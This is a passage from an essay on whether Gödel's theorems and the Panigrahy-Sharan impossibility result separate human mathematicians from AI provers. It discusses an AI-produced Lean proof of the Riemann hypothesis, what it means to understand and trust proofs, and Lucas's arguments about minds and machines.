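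Another proposal is that people understand proofs, while models only produce them. Reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis make it doubtful that meaning depends on understanding the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes the original Lean proof as code that no human has read through, and quotes Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians who accept the theorem on this basis still have a belief about the zeros of the zeta function, even though that belief rests entirely on checkers and the people who ran them.

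One could reply that these mathematicians understood the hypothesis long before the proof appeared. That is surely why their belief is about the zeta function. But then understanding the statement is what matters, and learners can gain that understanding from textbooks and conversation as well as from proofs. Most provers have also trained on mathematical writing. Gödel's theorems don't settle whether that training was enough for them to understand anything.

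In their December 2026 essay *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that formal checking leaves out something mathematicians value. For most of history, people who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and they could share those ideas with others. In principle, anyone can check such a proof without trusting anyone else. De Toffoli and Duede grant that these proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Mathematicians usually explain why such proofs are reliable by saying they could be formalized, but the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof.

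This is a good account of why many mathematicians find the Riemann proof disappointing. It doesn't show that AI proofs have to be unintelligible, since some of the difficulty comes from how Alpöge wrote this one. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no explanation in ordinary language and later said he would bet that most of the code was unnecessary. More importantly, De Toffoli and Duede discuss what justifies a mathematical belief. Someone who learns from a friend that a bridge has closed has weaker justification than someone who saw the barrier, but both have a belief about the bridge.

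Gödel thought our ability to find new axioms might set us apart from machines. It does separate mathematicians from Lean's kernel, which cannot judge whether an axiom is plausible. It separates them much less clearly from a model, which can suggest an axiom and give reasons for it. The model's reasons may come from what people have written, but so do most mathematicians' reasons. Few of them worked out for themselves why they should accept the axioms of ZFC.

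### A model trained with Lean is not Lean

The kernel rejects any proof that breaks its rules, but nothing forces a model to assert only what Lean proves. The model can write ordinary prose, make mistakes and contradict itself. If someone asks whether Lean is consistent, written Con(Lean), the model may say yes and explain how Mario Carneiro interpreted Lean in set theory. Benacerraf thought Maud might give this sort of informal argument. A model can give it even though no checker will ever properly reward it for proving Con(Lean) in Lean.

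If Lean is consistent, the model's "yes" is a mistake under the provability reading, just as accepting Con(ZFC) was for the model trained with Isabelle. A defender of that reading could reply that the model has one kind of state for writing prose and another for writing proofs. Evidence about the model's internal states could count for or against that claim.

A model is still a program, so Gödel's theorem can also apply to the set of all arithmetic sentences it would accept after unlimited reflection, with its mistakes corrected by some fixed procedure. If a program can list these sentences, and they are consistent and include enough arithmetic, the list leaves out some true arithmetic sentence. The same is true of an idealised mathematician who is a machine.

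Lucas conceded that a sufficiently complicated artificial system might "begin to have a mind of its own", but said it would then no longer count as a machine. He thought a system that could answer its Gödel question correctly would have shown that it had a mind. A model that correctly accepts Lean's Gödel sentence hasn't passed that test, because the test requires the model's own Gödel sentence. If Lucas is a machine that cannot identify its own program, he hasn't passed it either.

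### Accurate systems that people trust

A recent theorem may seem to bring back Lucas's conclusion for AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider systems that may answer a question or say "don't know", and define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. If it chooses its answers partly at random, every answer it might give has to be right.
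- A group of people *trusts* a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest case, the system A always finishes and gives the same answer each time. The proof uses a program that asks A about itself:

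```
ask A whether this program stops
if A answers "it stops":
    run forever
otherwise:
    stop
```

If A answered "it stops", the program would run forever and A would be wrong. So if A is accurate, it gives some other answer, and the program stops. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that the program stops, but A can never give that answer.

The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through large networks. For any size T, some network problem has a short proof that no route exists, but an accurate system needs about T steps to answer it. They also give a version for *calibrated* systems, whose stated probabilities are roughly right. If such a system always finishes, some program stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system will always say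 "don't know" about it.

The theorem depends on trust because people must assume that A is accurate to prove that the program stops. Suppose A vouches for a program only when Lean accepts a proof that it stops on every input. Trusting A then means assuming that what Lean proves about such programs is true, which implies Con(Lean). If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove this assumption. A language model that sometimes answers wrongly in prose isn't accurate in the required sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

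Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to show that human reasoning is strictly superior to AI, and the same argument applies to people. Suppose the program uses Anna's answer instead of A's, and Anna never gives a wrong answer. She can't answer that the program will stop, because it would then run forever. Friends who trust her can work out that it will stop, and so can an AI system that assumes she is accurate. Anna can work this out too, as long as she doesn't give that answer to the program.
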